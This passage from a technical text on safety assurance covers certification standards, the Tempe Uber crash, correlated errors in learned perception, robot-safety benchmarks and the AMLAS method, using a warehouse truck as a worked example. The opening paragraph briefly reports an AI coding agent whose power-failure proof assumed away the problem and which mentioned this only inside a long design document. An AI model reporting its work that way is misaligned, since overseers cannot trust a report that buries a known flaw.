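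A separate program checked the proofs, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich still had to read the theorems. One was supposed to show that files survive a power failure, but it assumed that the computer restarted each time with a brand-new disk, so it proved nothing about recovery. An agent had noted the problem in a long design document, and the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished. Their main theorem also permits the system to produce no output. A theorem like that would not be enough for the truck, because a program that froze while the motor was running would send no wrong commands and so would satisfy it.

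Wei and Zhu (2026) conclude in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* that AI-written code with minimal review cannot be certified under DO-178C, IEC 61508 or ISO 26262. Companies can still use an AI agent to draft code that then goes through the usual reviews and tests. Under DO-178C, they must qualify a tool, meaning show that it is dependable enough for its task, only if it replaces a required activity and nobody verifies its output. The agent therefore does not need to be qualified, but a proof checker that replaces some of the tests does.

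IEC 61508 requires evidence that a code-generating tool works as documented, or other measures to control its mistakes. A language model can give different answers to the same request, so a manufacturer will usually have to rely on checking the code. The draft third edition of the standard's software part, BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, keeps the requirements for development tools and extends its scope to classes of AI-related software.

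## Harm when nothing is broken: the limits of the intended function

Tests, proofs and failure analysis help little if a machine's intended behaviour is itself dangerous. Low sun can blind a camera that works perfectly, and a car running a correct program can hit someone because nobody wrote a rule for what that person was doing. ISO 26262 does not cover these cases, because it assumes a car is safe as long as it behaves as intended.

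The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken in a companion standard, ISO 21448. It applies to production road vehicles that rely on complex sensors and software to interpret their surroundings, at levels from driver assistance to full automation. ISO began drafting the second edition in July 2026. A committee is also reviewing a version for diggers and similar vehicles, ISO's *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*.

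### Insufficiencies and triggering conditions

A *functional insufficiency* is a weakness that is present even when nothing is broken. An *insufficiency of specification* is a gap or mistake in what the designers asked for, such as having no rule for an unusual road sign. A *performance insufficiency* is a technical limit, such as a sensor with too short a range.

The insufficiency does no harm until a *triggering condition* exposes it. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes hard on a motorway. The insufficiency is the system's poor object recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made that sign look like a car.

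ISO concedes that these insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, but they need different remedies. An engineer can look for a fault by comparing the car with its specification, but finding an insufficiency requires comparing the specification and the sensors with the world. The 2021 draft of the standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, included guidance on using STPA to find insufficiencies.

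Designers also have to consider foreseeable misuse. A driver may switch on a motorway assistant in a town, where it does not recognise stop signs, or fall asleep while the assistant is steering. Sleep does not cause a steering mistake, but it prevents the driver from correcting one, so a camera that fails to detect that the driver is asleep is also an insufficiency.

### How much risk may remain

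ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the designers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Designers deal with known hazardous scenarios by changing the design, restricting the machine's use or handing control to a person. They run varied tests to find unknown ones. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the industry standards association ASAM, describes the aim as safe behaviour in known scenarios and a sufficiently low chance of meeting an unknown, unsafe one.

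An *acceptance criterion* is the amount of risk that may remain, for example one accident in a given number of kilometres. A *validation target* is the test result needed as evidence that the machine meets this criterion, such as a certain number of hours without hazardous behaviour.

The warehouse truck's criterion is 10⁻³ failed stops a year, or one in 2.5 million encounters. Hardware failures already account for 92 per cent of this. If the person were crouching behind a pallet in one encounter in 10,000, and the truck failed to stop for half of these people, each truck would have one failed stop every eight years, which is 125 times the permitted rate.

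### Writing an operational design domain

Designers can limit the number of scenarios by stating the conditions in which the machine is designed to work, its *operational design domain*. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), also known as ISO 34503, divides these conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements (things that move, including the vehicle itself). ISO wrote it for road vehicles, but its list of zones includes a "freight distribution centre", so it suits the truck quite well:

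| Group | Attribute | Permitted conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zone | Aisles 1 to 30 of the warehouse, excluding the loading dock |
| Scenery | Floor | Dry concrete with a slope of at most 2 per cent |
| Environment | Light | 100 to 2,000 lux |
| Dynamic elements | People | On foot, moving at up to 1.5 m/s |
| Dynamic elements | Truck | Speed up to 2 m/s |

ISO wants measurable limits, such as "less than 2.5 mm of rain an hour" instead of "light rain". Limits can also depend on each other, so a car might be allowed 70 km/h on a dry day and 40 km/h in rain. A single limit for all situations can be needlessly strict. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested an AI driving model and found that one overall limit on sensor noise was too cautious in four of six scenarios.

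Everything inside a permitted zone belongs to the domain unless the designers exclude it. The truck's designers named the aisles as a permitted zone, so they have promised that the truck can cope with pallets left there and with people crouching behind the pallets, whether or not the designers considered these cases.

To make a test scenario, engineers combine conditions from the domain with a behaviour and then choose exact values. "A worker crosses the aisle" might become "a worker steps out 3.5 m ahead of a truck travelling at 2 m/s in 150 lux". They also test at and beyond the domain's limits, for example by checking that the truck will not start on the loading dock.

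With three values for each of the five attributes and four behaviours (crossing, standing, crouching and climbing), there are 972 combinations. Testing them at a minute each takes about 16 hours. With 15 attributes there would be 57 million combinations, which would take 109 years. Engineers therefore have to choose which combinations to test, and random sampling does not focus on the rare, dangerous cases. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) uses AI agents to look for such cases near the edge of the domain.

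Suppose the designers have added a camera to the truck since the STPA exercise, so that it can detect a worker standing on a shelf above the ankle-height scanner. They then examine two triggering conditions:

| Triggering condition | Insufficiency | Result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker crouches behind a pallet to read its label | Specification: the truck may pass pallets at 2 m/s | The worker emerges 1.5 m ahead, too close for the truck to stop | Pass pallets at 1 m/s |
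| Low sun shines along the aisle through an open door | Performance: the camera cannot pick out a person against the glare | The truck does not stop for a worker on the lowest shelf | Fit a blind to the door, and stop if the camera image is too bright |

The written domain also mistakenly limits only the general level of light. A light meter on the truck's roof might read 800 lux, well within the limits, while the sun shines straight into the camera's lens. The designers should add a limit on glare in the camera's view.

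### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber was testing an automated driving system on a modified Volvo in Tempe, Arizona. The car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. The crash happened within the limits Uber had set for the system, which allowed it to drive by day or night, but only on mapped routes, at up to 72 km/h, and not in heavy rain or snow.

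NTSB investigators reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
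| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane, so the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room left to steer around it; the system holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

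The car was travelling at 63 km/h when it hit her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system detected the woman in good time but could not correctly predict her path. It based each prediction on the object's earlier positions and on how objects of that class usually move. Whenever the classification changed, it discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated the woman as a new object with no history, even though she was walking steadily across the road. Its predictions assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were, but included no assumption that pedestrians would cross away from a crossing. The system could still have predicted this from a pedestrian's movement, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

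Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The system also braked hard only if that would prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that the system could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and that braking could increase by only 5 m/s² each second. The car would therefore have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, but only 1.2 seconds remained, so removing the delay alone would not have helped much.

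Better prediction would have helped much more. Uber later ran the sensor data through newer software that kept an object's earlier positions and took into account that people might cross anywhere. By Uber's account, the software recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the time of impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it.

The Volvo's own emergency braking might also have saved her, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the automated system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to below 16 km/h in the others. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre, Thatcham Research, got similar results on a test track.

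The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

The causes can be sorted as follows:

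| Cause | Type |
|---|---|
| The system did not expect people to cross away from crossings | Insufficiency of specification |
| It discarded an object's earlier positions when the classification changed | Insufficiency of specification |
| It never recognised a person pushing a bicycle | Performance insufficiency |
| It delayed braking and did not brake hard to soften a collision | Insufficiency of specification |
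| Uber switched off the Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it | Organisational failure |
| The operator watched her phone | Foreseeable misuse, which Uber did too little to prevent |
| Uber had one operator per car, few checks and no dedicated safety manager | Organisational failure |

None of the causes in the table is a fault as ISO 26262 defines the term. The system reported no sensor or system failures, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car. The labels are retrospective, because ISO did not publish the first version of ISO 21448 until 2019.

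Uber already knew about the main triggering condition, pedestrians crossing the road outside marked crossings. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had encountered such pedestrians, and their training covered these situations. Uber relied on the operators, its weakest safeguard, to handle them. Not acting on a known insufficiency was therefore also an organisational failure.

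### Can the list ever be complete?

Critics of scenario lists argue that nobody can list everything that might happen in an open world, and standards writers and researchers largely agree. ISO accepts that no practical domain description will cover everything in the place where a vehicle operates. In *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024), McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues think the only realistic way to look for an autonomous system's hazards is scenario by scenario, which leaves open whether there are enough scenarios. Only 12 of the 186 papers that *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) reviews deal with uncertainty about scenarios.

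Engineers can model the environment instead of listing events. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes describing the domain with probabilities. *CUBICS* (2026) divides it into cells, adds up the risk from each and updates the total with evidence from operation. Such models help engineers find neglected combinations of conditions and test the likely ones first.

Causal models trace harm back to its causes. Zeller's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* extends fault trees to include insufficiencies and their triggering conditions. In a trial on a small rover, the tree showed which combinations could lead to a collision, but Zeller had no method for assigning probabilities to the insufficiencies.

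Both kinds of model, like an STPA diagram, include only what somebody thought to put in them. Suppose a worker carries a large mirror across the aisle. The scanner's beam bounces off it and the camera films a reflection of empty shelves, so the truck keeps going. If the model has no entry for reflective goods, calculating every combination in it will not reveal this danger.

Another response is to keep monitoring the machines after release, as ISO 21448 requires. If someone carries a mirror in front of a truck once in a million encounters, it will happen about once in 20 years in a warehouse with 20 trucks. A manufacturer that collects reports from 1,000 trucks will learn of it two or three times a year. But the first report may be of an injury, and a company can know about a problem and leave it in place, as happened in Tempe.

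Monitoring also gives a rough idea of how much is still unknown. Suppose the 20 trucks record 50,000 encounters in a year, including five situations that each happened only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, a common statistical rule, the chance that a future encounter will involve something new is about five in 50,000, or one in 10,000, provided the warehouse does not change. If the truck fails to stop in only 1 per cent of those new encounters, the failures will be two and a half times its whole allowance.

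The strongest reply is to restrict the domain physically. McDermid and colleagues point to driverless trains such as London's Docklands Light Railway, which have good safety records. Barriers keep people off the tracks, and signals control the traffic. The warehouse could likewise gate its aisles and cut the trucks' power when someone opens a gate. The designers would then no longer have to anticipate the mirror, the pallet or the sun, but the gates would need to work, and people could no longer share the aisles with the trucks.

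Public roads do not allow such strict separation, but a lower speed gives some protection even in situations nobody anticipated. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited its cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and to 40 km/h. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 29 m to stop from 72 km/h, but only about 9 m from 40 km/h.

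## What changes when a component is learned

The truck's new camera needs software to find people in its images. Nobody knows how to write rules that do this reliably, so engineers train a neural network. They run it on thousands of labelled pictures and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers mostly match the labels. The result is a *learned component*, whose behaviour comes from data rather than written rules.

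McDermid and colleagues argue that existing safety processes remain valid for autonomous systems but need additions, especially where learned components perceive the surroundings or make decisions. Engineers can see the gaps when they apply the "4+1" principles of software safety to the truck's person detector.

### A person detector and the five principles

Principle 1 calls for requirements that cover every way the software could contribute to a hazard. Designers can still write a requirement for a learned component, such as "report every person within 3 m", but they cannot fully define "person". The definition should include a pair of legs below a stack of boxes but not a coat on a hook, and such cases are endless. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli, Lawton and colleagues, 2019) calls this lack of a complete specification the *semantic gap*.

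Under principle 2, engineers break a requirement into more detailed ones without losing its intent. For the braking program, "stop for people" becomes "brake when the distance falls to 3.02 m". Engineers can't do this for the detector, because nobody can state which combinations of pixels make up a person. The National Academies explain that a set of training examples takes the place of the written specification. Engineers can specify how many pictures they need and how clothing, posture and light should vary, but no collection contains every image the camera might record. They therefore have to assume that the network will produce reasonable outputs for images that fall between its examples, and some learning algorithms do this poorly.

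Under Principle 3, there must be evidence that the software meets its requirements. A reviewer can point to the line of the braking program that compares the distance with 3.02 m, but no line of the network's code corresponds to "crouching person", because millions of weights together produce each answer. Structural coverage also loses its meaning. The network does the same multiplications and additions for every image, so one picture of an empty aisle can run every statement, even if the weights are random. Formal proofs cover only narrow properties and do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing. The National Academies expect significant error rates to remain, partly because objects hide one another and partly because learning is statistical.

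Hazards that the design itself introduces (principle 4) can now come from the training data. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Engineers call this a *shortcut*. The truck's detector could learn to look for high-visibility vests because nearly everyone in the training pictures wore one. Neither reading the code nor testing on pictures from the same warehouse would reveal this. Labelling mistakes can also create hazards. If the people who labelled the pictures overlooked workers sitting on pallets, training would teach the network to ignore such workers.

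The last principle, "4+1", is that the strength of the evidence should match the risk, but many techniques that IEC 61508 recommends for higher integrity levels depend on written requirements and readable code. Engineers can plot how a network's accuracy improves with more data and estimate how much data they need to reach a given average accuracy. However, a network with high average accuracy can still have a high error rate in rare situations, which is why the National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards.

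### The gap on the truck

Suppose the truck relies on the detector alone, and the detector misses 0.5 per cent of the people who step into the truck's path. With 2,500 encounters a year, the truck fails to stop 12.5 times. The designers allowed 0.001 failed stops a year, so the detector's miss rate would have to be 12,500 times lower.

They could add a second detector and stop the truck if either one reports a person. To meet the target, the second would have to miss at most one person in 12,500 (8 × 10⁻⁵), and its misses would have to be independent of the first's. A company that could build a detector that accurate would have little need for the first.

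### The same mistake in every frame

A camera takes more than one image of each person. If the 0.5 per cent miss rate applied to single images and the misses were independent, the detector would miss someone three times in a row only once in 8 million encounters, which is well within the allowance.

But the cause of the first miss is usually still there a moment later. A worker in grey overalls in front of grey shelving will be just as hard to detect in the next image. According to *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety argument for driving software, rain may disturb each measurement separately, but an oncoming car whose surface reflects the sensor's signal badly will cause the same error in every frame.

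A tracker links detections over time, but it can bridge only short gaps. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. At 30 images a second, 14 misses take less than half a second. The usual mathematics of tracking treats detections at different moments as independent, but *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) points out that detections close together in time are highly correlated.

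An average miss rate is a poor measure of danger. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. Raising the detection rate prevented more collisions only until the rate reached about 75 per cent. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more.

### The same mistake in different models

Separately trained networks tend to fail on the same inputs, as do programs written separately by students or by the AI agents that Ron and colleagues tested. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated ...*, trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or objects in small photographs, and measured the correlation between the two networks' errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the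 networks always fail together.

The correlation was 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks were trained on the same images and 0.57 to 0.66 when they were trained on different ones. Changing the network's structure or starting weights made almost no difference. On the images where the two networks were most confident, their errors coincided almost perfectly, so agreement between two confident networks is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it appears. Special training could remove the correlation, but it made the individual networks worse. These were simple tasks with high error rates, and a pedestrian detector may behave differently.

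Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, also found shared errors when they ran up to five detectors on images from a driving simulator. The first detector was wrong about 19.4 per cent of objects, counting both false alarms and misses, and all five were wrong about 4.4 per cent. If each had been wrong as often as the first, and independently, all five would have been wrong about only 0.03 per cent or so. Combining detectors of similar design helped least. Two versions of YOLO shared errors on 14.5 per cent of objects, while two detectors of different designs, FCOS and SSD, shared errors on 7.1 per cent, even though SSD was the least accurate of the original five.

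Detectors' misses are less correlated when they use different sensors. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compared a detector that uses cameras with one that uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Within 10 m of the car, the camera detector missed 18.7 per cent of objects and the lidar detector missed 15.6 per cent. Both detectors missed the same 5.2 per cent of objects, compared with 2.9 per cent if their misses had been independent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16. For pedestrians at all distances, the correlation was about 0.31. The miss rates are high because the comparison counts every labelled object, including barely visible ones, and requires a close match in position.

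Gottschalk and colleagues give a formula for what correlation does to a pair of detectors. If each misses a small share *p* of people and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both miss a share of about *ρp* + *p*². For two truck detectors that each miss 0.5 per cent, this gives:

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Failed stops a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent errors | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | A hypothetical, very weak correlation | 0.19 |
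| 0.16 | Camera and lidar within 10 m | 2.1 |
| 0.6 | Networks trained on separate pictures | 7.6 |

Even the first row exceeds the allowance by a factor of 60. With the much better second detector, which has a miss rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵, a correlation of 0.01 between the two detectors would still put the truck at 17 times its allowance. The designers would also have to prove that the correlation is low, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes about as much data as testing the pair directly.

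Sensors can also fail together because of faults that occur before the software combines their data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the examples of a frozen image and a calibration error that shifts positions while each sensor still appears to work normally.

### When conditions differ from the training data

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a component was trained on and the data it receives in use. The National Academies name three causes. The training data may leave out part of the operational design domain, it may come from a simulator that does not quite match reality, or cases that were rare in training may become common in use. The third often happens when a medical imaging system is moved from a university hospital to one with a very different mix of patients.

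The truck could have the same problem. Suppose the 0.5 per cent miss rate was measured in a warehouse where 15 people in 16 wear high-visibility vests, and the detector misses 0.2 per cent of them and 5 per cent of everyone else. If the company moved the truck to a building where half the people are visitors without vests, the same detector would miss 2.6 per cent of people, and the truck would fail to stop 65 times a year.

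Detectors usually attach a confidence score to each detection, and the truck could slow down when the score is low. This works only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that detections with a score of 0.9 are right nine times out of ten. Calibration takes relatively little data, but the National Academies stress that the data must closely resemble what the component will encounter in use. Scores calibrated on data from the day shift may be wrong at night. If the detector misses a visitor entirely, there may be no low score to slow the truck down.

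Another safeguard is a *novelty detector*, which raises an alarm when an input differs too much from the training data. To close the truck's gap by itself, the novelty detector would have to raise an alarm for all but 8 of every 100,000 people the person detector misses.

The National Academies doubt that novelty detection can ever be perfect, because networks learn to represent only what their training task requires. If everyone in the training pictures was standing, the network did not have to learn to represent posture, and it may confuse someone lying on the floor with a roll of packing material. Engineers can keep some unusual objects out of the training data and use them for testing, but they have to assume that future surprises will resemble those objects, which they cannot check before the machine is in use. Software that checks whether the truck is inside its operational design domain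 makes similar errors if it relies on learned vision.

On street scenes, *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) found that light fog was hard to detect but did little harm to the networks' performance, and that detection improved as the fog did more damage. This is somewhat encouraging, but it need not hold for other changes. In the example, a visitor's coat is ordinary, yet it makes a miss 25 times as likely. The worker carrying a mirror is an even harder case, because the camera records a familiar picture of empty shelves.

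### Models without internal interfaces

The person detector has a defined function. In the typical driverless car that the National Academies describe, eight vision components send their results to software that combines them, and other modules plan a path and control the car. Engineers can set a requirement for each connection between these components. For example, they can require the detector to report people within a certain time, and the planner to keep the car a certain distance from everyone the detector reports.

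An *end-to-end* driving model replaces most of this chain with one network that turns sensor data into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. The network need not output a list of people, and designers cannot apply a limit on missed people without one. Accidents also become harder to explain. After the Tempe crash, investigators could trace how Uber's software had kept reclassifying the woman. With an end-to-end model, they might have had only the sensor data and the commands. Designers can train such a model to also output a list of objects or an explanation of its actions, but its commands may not depend on either.

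*Vision-language-action* (VLA) models also take instructions in ordinary language, which creates a new kind of hazard. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passenger who tells the car to reverse when someone is behind it. Its hazard analysis of SimLingo, a driving model that runs in a simulator, therefore requires the model to reject dangerous instructions. This requirement applies to the behaviour of the whole model because there is no separate module for judging instructions.

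### Robots that succeed unsafely

Developers usually judge VLA models for robot arms by whether they complete a task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether 24 models acted safely in simulation. It counted a run as unsafe if, for instance, the robot pressed on something with more than 200 newtons (about the weight of 20 kg), tilted a held object by more than 15 degrees or pushed an object that wasn't part of the task more than 5 mm.

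Fifteen models completed over 90 per cent of their tabletop tasks, but 18 to 28 per cent of their runs were unsafe. In a simulated kitchen, 38 to 56 per cent of each model's successful runs broke at least one rule. Models that completed more tasks were not necessarily safer. One model completed 43 per cent of the kitchen tasks and another 82 per cent, yet about half of each model's runs were unsafe.

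Some of these violations are trivial, such as nudging a salt shaker by 6 mm. In one task, every successful run by every model broke a rule, which may mean the rule is too strict for that task. The scenes contained no people, so the results do not measure how often such a robot would injure someone. In a small trial with a real robot arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included tests with simulated human hands. In the hardest of these, the robot had to avoid a hand holding an unfamiliar object. The best model completed 51 per cent of the trials and collided in 10 per cent. A conventional motion planner completed 87 per cent without any collisions.

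General-purpose vision-language models are not yet dependable enough to watch for such accidents. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, asked three of them to judge whether a robot was touching something or about to. The best scored 56 per cent on a measure that weights all categories equally. *SafeCasa* (2026) trained models on examples of safe and unsafe household tasks and still found reliable detection difficult.

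### What rules cannot do

The comparison with the motion planner is less damning than it looks because the simulator gave the planner privileged information about the scene. A real robot has to work out where everything is from its sensors, and in a cluttered kitchen that usually takes a learned component, which can make errors of its own.

Learned models can also handle some situations that nobody programmed them for. When Cui and colleagues removed the obstacles from a table, the robot moved straight to its target, although its training examples contained many detours. Unfamiliar objects raised its collision rate only from 2.7 to 3.3 per cent, while rearranging the objects raised it to 6.3 per cent. Yu and colleagues expect the same flexibility from VLA driving models, which already do well on simulated routes. The rules in Uber's software did not account for people crossing the road away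 from a crossing. A model trained on enough recordings of people doing so might have predicted the woman's path.

Training can improve safety as well as skill. Fan and colleagues trained one model to favour its safe successes over its unsafe ones, and the share of safe runs rose from 85 to 91 per cent on average. In the test with the human hand, ten times as many training examples cut the collision rate from 12.7 to 10 per cent. Both improvements still leave failure rates far above the truck's limit of one failure in 2.5 million encounters.

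The truck does not need to recognise people, so its designers have an easier option. A scanner that covers the full height of the aisle can trigger the brakes for any object, using a rule simple enough to check line by line. The truck will also stop for loose plastic wrapping, so the warehouse will lose some time. A car on a motorway cannot brake hard for every plastic bag, so its software has to tell a bag from a person.

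## Specifying and verifying a learned component

A full-height scanner can stop the truck for anything in its path, but it cannot protect someone who steps out from the side of the aisle less than 3 m ahead unless the truck has already slowed down. At 1 m/s, the truck needs only 1 m to stop. Racks line every aisle, so slowing for any object at the side would keep the truck at 1 m/s all day. It still needs a person detector so that it can slow down only for people.

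This job is easier than stopping the truck without help from the scanner. Suppose railings along the racks have cut such close encounters to about one every 125 years for each truck. Hardware failures already account for 92 per cent of the allowance of 10⁻³ failed stops a year. A detector that misses one in 100 of the people who step out would account for the other 8 per cent, assuming these people are no harder to detect than anyone else. Engineers can hope to demonstrate a miss rate of one in 100, but not one in 2.5 million.

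### AMLAS, stage by stage

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a method from the University of York. Each of its six stages produces evidence and part of a written argument that a learned component is safe enough. The method is mainly for components that learn from labelled examples before release. Its worked example is a camera system that finds stop signs for a driverless car.

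In the first stage, which sets the scope, the team states what the component has to achieve in its surroundings, without mentioning machine learning. For the truck, this could be "Slow to 1 m/s before coming within 3 m of a person at the side of the aisle." The truck needs 2.5 m to slow down, including the 1 m it travels before the brakes act, so it has to detect the person from at least 5.5 m away.

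In the second stage, the team turns this into requirements it can measure on a network. The stop-sign detector has to find signs in 95 per cent of the video frames taken within 80 m of them. If that is an average over all signs, a detector could meet it and never detect one sign in 20. The requirements also allow the detector to report a nonexistent sign in up to 1 per cent of frames. At 30 frames a second, that allows a false stop sign about every three seconds, so the car must not react to a sign detected in only one frame.

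The truck's designers avoid the first problem by counting people instead of images. Their camera can recognise a person from 8 m and takes ten images a second, which gives it 12 images before the truck reaches the 5.5 m mark. They require the detector to report at least 99 in 100 people in two successive images out of those 12.

Paterson and colleagues combine misses, false alarms and position errors into a single score that must be at least 0.90. A combined score makes networks easier to compare, but accurate position estimates can offset missed signs. The team therefore has to show that a network with this score also meets each of the original requirements.

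AMLAS also calls for robustness, which means the detector must still meet its requirement when conditions vary. The truck's designers list three levels of light, two kinds of clothing (with and without a high-visibility vest), three postures and three degrees of obstruction, which make 54 combinations. The stop-sign example lists six features of weather, light and signs, whose values make 1,728 combinations.

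The third stage deals with data, which the team checks against four criteria:

| Criterion | Question | Requirement for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Do the pictures resemble what the camera will see? | All pictures come from the truck's model of camera, mounted at the same height, in warehouses with similar racks |
| Completeness | Do they cover the listed conditions? | The pictures include people in all 54 combinations |
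| Balance | Are there enough examples of each class? | Half the pictures show people, and half show none but include coats on hooks and rolls of packing material |
| Accuracy | Are the labels right? | Each box surrounds the whole person, including any part behind a pallet, and a second person checks it |

Real data rarely meets such requirements at first. In the stop-sign example, the pictures come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the team has to remove pictures of signs that British roads do not have. It has too few pictures of heavy rain, so it adds artificial ones. Some wildlife warnings are so rare that the team merges them into one class. This balances the class sizes, but the network can no longer distinguish these warnings, which is acceptable only if the car should react to all of them the same way.

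In the fourth stage, developers train many candidate networks and log the reasons for their choices. They then test the candidates on data they did not use for training. Suppose one candidate misses 0.6 per cent of people and slows the truck unnecessarily 40 times a day, while another misses 0.9 per cent and does so five times a day. Both meet the requirement. The truck's designers specify that they will choose the candidate with the fewest false alarms among those that miss no more than 1 per cent, because staff tired of false alarms may switch the detector off.

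The fifth stage is verification. The team needs data that the developers have never seen, and it should be deliberately difficult. For the car, it includes partly hidden signs in fog and poor light. The truck's detector must not miss anyone in 300 recorded approaches for each of the 54 combinations, or 16,200 approaches in all. Recording the same worker 300 times would not count. A detector that missed one person in 100 would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 approaches without a miss.

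Finally, the team installs the network in the truck. The truck's computer is smaller than the one used for training, so the team may have to round the network's weights, which can change its outputs. The team therefore repeats the verification tests on the truck's computer, after installation and after every update, and requires each output within 100 milliseconds.

Using a learned component can also reveal hazards that the first stage missed. Paterson and colleagues mention a system for diagnosing prostate cancer that correctly detected the disease but marked too little of the affected tissue. The team had not thought of this hazard and had to revise its analysis.

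Researchers have applied AMLAS to sepsis treatment, emergency braking for pedestrians and wildfire alerts. These projects show that the method can be used in practice, but not that it makes components safer. Paterson and colleagues also leave open how to define precise safety metrics and justify the data criteria. A team can follow all six stages and still choose the wrong list of conditions.

### One estimate for each situation

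Average performance on difficult test data is even less informative than usual, because it depends on how many hard cases the team included. *CUBICS* proposes estimating performance separately for each situation and then combining the estimates.

An engineer supplies a list of situations, such as "foggy, at dawn or dusk", the number of people the detector found and missed in each, and how often each situation occurs. If the detector found *r* people and missed *s*, the estimated detection rate is

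(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The extra numbers act like one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. They hardly matter when there is plenty of data, but they prevent extreme conclusions when there is little. For instance, the test data contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The formula gives a detection rate of 33 per cent instead of zero. Each estimate also has an uncertainty of 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2), which is 1 with no data and approaches 0 as data accumulates.

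The main experiment used a current detector, YOLOv12, and 10,000 labelled road images. For people, some of the results were:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

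The pooled figure looks very certain and doesn't show the poor result in fog. Weighting the estimate for each situation by how often that situation occurs gives the same 65 per cent, but with about 21 times the uncertainty, because some of the estimates are based on very little data.

*CUBICS* treats foggy dawns mainly as a case for more testing, but we can already learn something from the results for the 22 people. If the detections were independent, the true rate is very probably between 10 and 44 per cent, so the detector is clearly worse at foggy dawns than in clear daylight. However, several of the 22 may have been in the same picture, which would weaken the evidence.

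If the warehouse company estimated the miss rate separately for people with and without high-visibility vests, it would see the risk before moving the truck to a building with many visitors. Suppose the team records 1,600 approaches, and the detector misses 3 of 1,500 people with vests and 5 of 100 without. The overall miss rate of 0.5 per cent meets the requirement. The *CUBICS* formula gives a miss rate of 0.3 per cent with vests and 5.9 per cent without. If visitors without vests make up half the people in the new building, weighting the two rates equally gives a predicted miss rate of about 3.1 per cent.

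The machine may be unable to identify its situation with certainty. If the detector misses an object when the machine's estimated probability of dim light is 80 per cent, *CUBICS* adds 0.8 of a miss to the record for dim light and 0.2 to the record for normal light. If the machine often misjudges the situation, these records make the situations look more alike than they are. When the experimenters counted results from clear days as results from foggy dawns, the estimate of the detector's performance in fog improved, although the detector itself had not.

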